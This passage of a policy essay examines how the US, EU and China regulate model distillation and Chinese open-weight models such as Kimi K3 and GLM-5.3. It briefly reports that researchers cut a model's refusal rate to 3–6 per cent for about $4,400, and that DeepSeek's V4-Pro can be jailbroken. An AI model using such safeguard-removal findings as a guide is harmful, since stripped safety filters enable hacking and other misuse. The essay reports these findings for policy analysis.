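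The first two objections are well founded. The bill sets no minimum number of requests, so a university team that trains a model on 10,000 answers could be put on the same list as a company that collects 13 million. It also covers any foreign copier, not just Chinese ones. A research group in Munich could be listed if the developer, which writes its own terms, forbids training on the answers.

In other respects the bill is too narrow. It protects only closed models, so anyone could still distil OpenAI's gpt-oss. The definition also depends on querying, so a laboratory that buys transcripts from a reseller may fall outside it.

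A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST write voluntary standards for defending models against distillation from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing. Representative Pat Harrigan, one of the bill's two sponsors, told Johnson that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10 per cent of the cost. The guidance would add little at OpenAI or Anthropic, which already have such defences, but could help a smaller company that hosts a capable model and has no team to develop them.

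### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument about restricting open-weight models reached a critical point in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model but before it released the weights.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3 |
| 23 July | British and American government testers publish their assessment of K3's hacking skills |
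| 24 July | American technology companies publish a letter against restrictions |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights |
| 18 September | Tom's Hardware reports that China has warned of countermeasures |

CyberScoop reported that Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models. He also accused the company of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies whose covert distillation amounted to theft.

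The same officials defended open models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios calling legitimate distillation vital to open innovation. But many in the industry feared a ban, partly because the administration had earlier considered using the Entity List to address the risks of open models. Another option was to bar government agencies and their suppliers from using Chinese models, according to a CNBC report reposted on Slashdot.

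Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies signed the letter of 24 July. Its main request was to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The signatories wanted the United States to build a strong open ecosystem. Nvidia sells chips to those who run open models, and Meta publishes them, so both would lose business under a broad restriction. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argued publicly against banning Chinese models.

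Three days later Moonshot put K3's weights online. K3 had 2.8 trillion weights, making it the largest open-weight model to date, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Moonshot also published tools for running it efficiently, and Alibaba said that servers with its own chips could run it. After that, a ban could limit who used K3 in the United States but could not keep the model from the public.

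Supporters of restrictions worry about misuse, dependence on Chinese suppliers, and rewarding companies that copy. K3 gave little support to the worry about misuse, since the government testers found it well behind the leading American models at hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 soon gave it more. In November the House Homeland Security Committee cited an unnamed American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's estimate would put GLM-5.3 somewhat below that level.

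The committee also describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is one of the few public cases of serious crime linked to an open-weight model, and it strengthens the argument for restriction. The argument would be stronger if we knew that the attacker had run downloaded weights rather than used DeepSeek's API, where the company could have closed the account.

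China rejected the accusations and called the threats of sanctions and bans "technological bullying", according to DW. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that K3 owed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources. By September, China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

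The US government did not ban Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said companies' own defences could make government action less urgent.

### Sanctions so far

The United States had not sanctioned any Chinese developer for distillation by the end of November 2026. Zhou found no such action up to mid-October, and a month later Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to use the Entity List. The government added seven companies to the list on 25 November, but they are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and the stated reason was the risk that they would divert advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

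Z.ai has been on the Entity List under its older name, Zhipu, since January 2025 for allegedly helping the Chinese military. The list restricts only what others may supply to Z.ai, so it does little to limit access to open weights that people can download. Since the listing, Z.ai has published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in July to investigate an intrusion. Axios wrote that listing a Chinese laboratory would effectively cut off American access to its models, but that doesn't match what happened with Z.ai.

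Freezing a company's property would go further, because Americans could no longer do business with it. Just Security warns that this would disrupt payments, hosting and licences, and put American firms with products built on Chinese weights in a difficult legal position. It recommends exemptions and a period for winding down. Even with a freeze, people outside American jurisdiction could still use every file the company had already published.

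Other measures seem to have hurt Chinese developers more than the threat of sanctions. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, describes delays to GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from Z.ai, which had planned to release it in November. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective defences against distillation. A November rule on remote access to American chips could push the launch into 2027, and Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. These accounts are anonymous, and a model with 3 trillion weights could be late for many reasons, but nobody has offered as much evidence that the threat of sanctions has had an effect.

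### The House chairs' report

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Their 12 recommendations are not binding, but they are a fair guide to what Congress may try next. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including an American open-weight programme, a standard for documenting where a model comes from, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

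The chairmen compare Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. American carriers bought Huawei equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that a model is even harder to trace because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

The evidence from the three companies, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), supports only part of this comparison. A model may be harder to find than a radio mast, but it is usually much easier to replace. Airbnb's assistant, which uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen, handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. DoorDash had authorised 25 Chinese model families for substantial use. It told the chairmen that replacing one of these models could take six months, but that it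 could move most other uses to different models almost immediately.

According to the report, researchers also cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent, at an estimated cost of $4,400. This is strong evidence of the risk of misuse, but barring Chinese models from federal contract work would not stop a criminal from doing the same. The chairmen's recommendations on sharing threat information and strengthening defences are more relevant to that danger.

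Two proposals in Congress would also restrict what the government buys and uses. The China FIREWALL Act would forbid federal agencies to use models from "foreign entities of concern" or to buy software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would apply to the Defense Department and to models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. It would also cover derivative models, including those fine-tuned or distilled from a listed model. Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

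### Would a ban, a buying rule or duties on hosts work best?

A national ban comes too late for a file that people all over the world already have. Kimi K3 would take up

2.8 trillion × 4 / 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

at 4 bits per weight, which takes about three hours to download at 1 gigabit per second. An American ban could make Hugging Face delete its copy, but not a Chinese site or a private server in Brazil. Meta had the same problem with the LLaMA torrent.

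A ban also mainly stops legitimate users, because criminals are less likely to obey it. If 1,000 American companies and ten criminal groups used K3, and 99 per cent of the companies but none of the criminal groups obeyed the ban, it would stop 990 legitimate users and no criminals. Some of those companies would be using the model for defence, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

A ban that only law-abiding companies obey can still be enough if the aim is to avoid dependence on Chinese suppliers. A government purchasing rule can achieve much of the same at a lower cost. The government can refuse to pay a supplier that breaks the rule, and a supplier that lies about its product risks a lawsuit for three times the damage. Violations are hard to prove, however, because a supplier may not disclose which model it built on, as happened with Cursor and Kimi. A rule that covers distilled models, as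 Section 1651 would, is even harder to enforce, because no test can reliably show that one model was trained on another's answers.

Neither measure does much about misuse. Duties on hosts, the companies that run open-weight models for paying customers, look more promising for the largest models. Few people own a computer that can hold K3's 1.4 terabytes in fast memory, so most users will rent chips or go through a host. Two servers with eight H200 chips each would be enough, and together they would cost about $48 an hour at the rental price assumed earlier. A law could require hosts to check who their customers are, keep filters on and store records for a time. This would restore some of the controls that a developer gives up when it publishes the weights.

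Such duties wouldn't reach people who run a model on their own machines, and many of the altered models on Hugging Face are small enough for a laptop. A criminal could also rent chips in a country without such rules. But the models that worry governments most are among the largest, so duties on hosts would reduce misuse more than a ban would, especially if several countries adopted them together. Industry groups already object to the work H.R. 8283 would create for cloud companies, according to Just Security, and duties on every host would create more.

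### What the EU exempts

The European Union regulates the developer, wherever it is based. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

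EU rules partly exempt open models. Their developers do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and developers based outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. All developers of open models must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

To qualify, the developer must publish the weights under a free and open-source licence. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that limit use above a certain number of users or require separate commercial agreements for some uses. The MIT licence qualifies. Meta's licence for Llama 4 does not, because it has a limit of 700 million users. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably does not either, because larger hosts need a separate agreement.

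The exemption ends when a model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is

calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and the largest Llama 3.1 model uses all 405 billion.

DeepSeek V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Llama 3.1: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

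V3 falls below the threshold and Llama 3.1 well above it, although V3 did better on many tests. Training compute is a crude measure of danger, and distillation makes it cruder, because a developer can make a model more capable by training it on another model's answers, which takes much less compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has very many users.

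In the EU, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply whether or not the weights are public. However, the EU's voluntary code of practice for such developers does not require protection against theft once the developer has published the weights, or if the model is less capable than one that people can already download. The second exemption is based on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that from models already available, so it covers more models each time a more capable open model is released.

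The Act barely applies to people who alter a copy. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. At $3 per chip-hour, $4,400 buys about 1,470 hours. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the total is about 2 × 10²¹ calculations. A third of the systemic-risk threshold is more than a thousand times that. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the market, but existing copies remain. The Act also does not make distillation an offence, so developers in Europe have to rely on contracts and other private claims.

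### China's rules

China promotes open weights and regulates chatbots mainly as services. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer the technology as a service to the public in mainland China. A chatbot that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. The measures exempt developers that don't offer a service to the Chinese public, so publishing weights for others to download does not in itself trigger these duties. Most leading Chinese developers also run a chatbot in China, and they must comply with the measures for that service.

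Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, a service should, among other things, refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of test questions that it ought not to answer, many of them political. Passing this test is weak evidence that the model can resist a determined attacker. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, refuses direct requests but can be jailbroken. A service can also use filters to pass, and someone who obtains the weights doesn't get those filters. China's non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework* warns that flaws in a base model can spread to models built on it, but sets no threshold above which a developer must keep its weights private.

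China's economic policy favours releasing models openly. The House chairmen cite an instruction from China's cabinet, the State Council, to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who describe cheap exports as a way to create lasting dependence. Chinese planners want AI above all to raise industrial productivity, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). Open release helps with this because a factory can adapt free model weights to its own machines. Productivity is reason enough to support open release, though China may also want to make foreign users dependent.

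Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, which would be the most obvious countermeasure to an American ban. Such a restriction would affect only future models, since Airbnb and other foreign users would keep the weights they already have. Companies that had counted on a free successor every few months would have to pay for a hosted model or keep using one that gradually falls behind.
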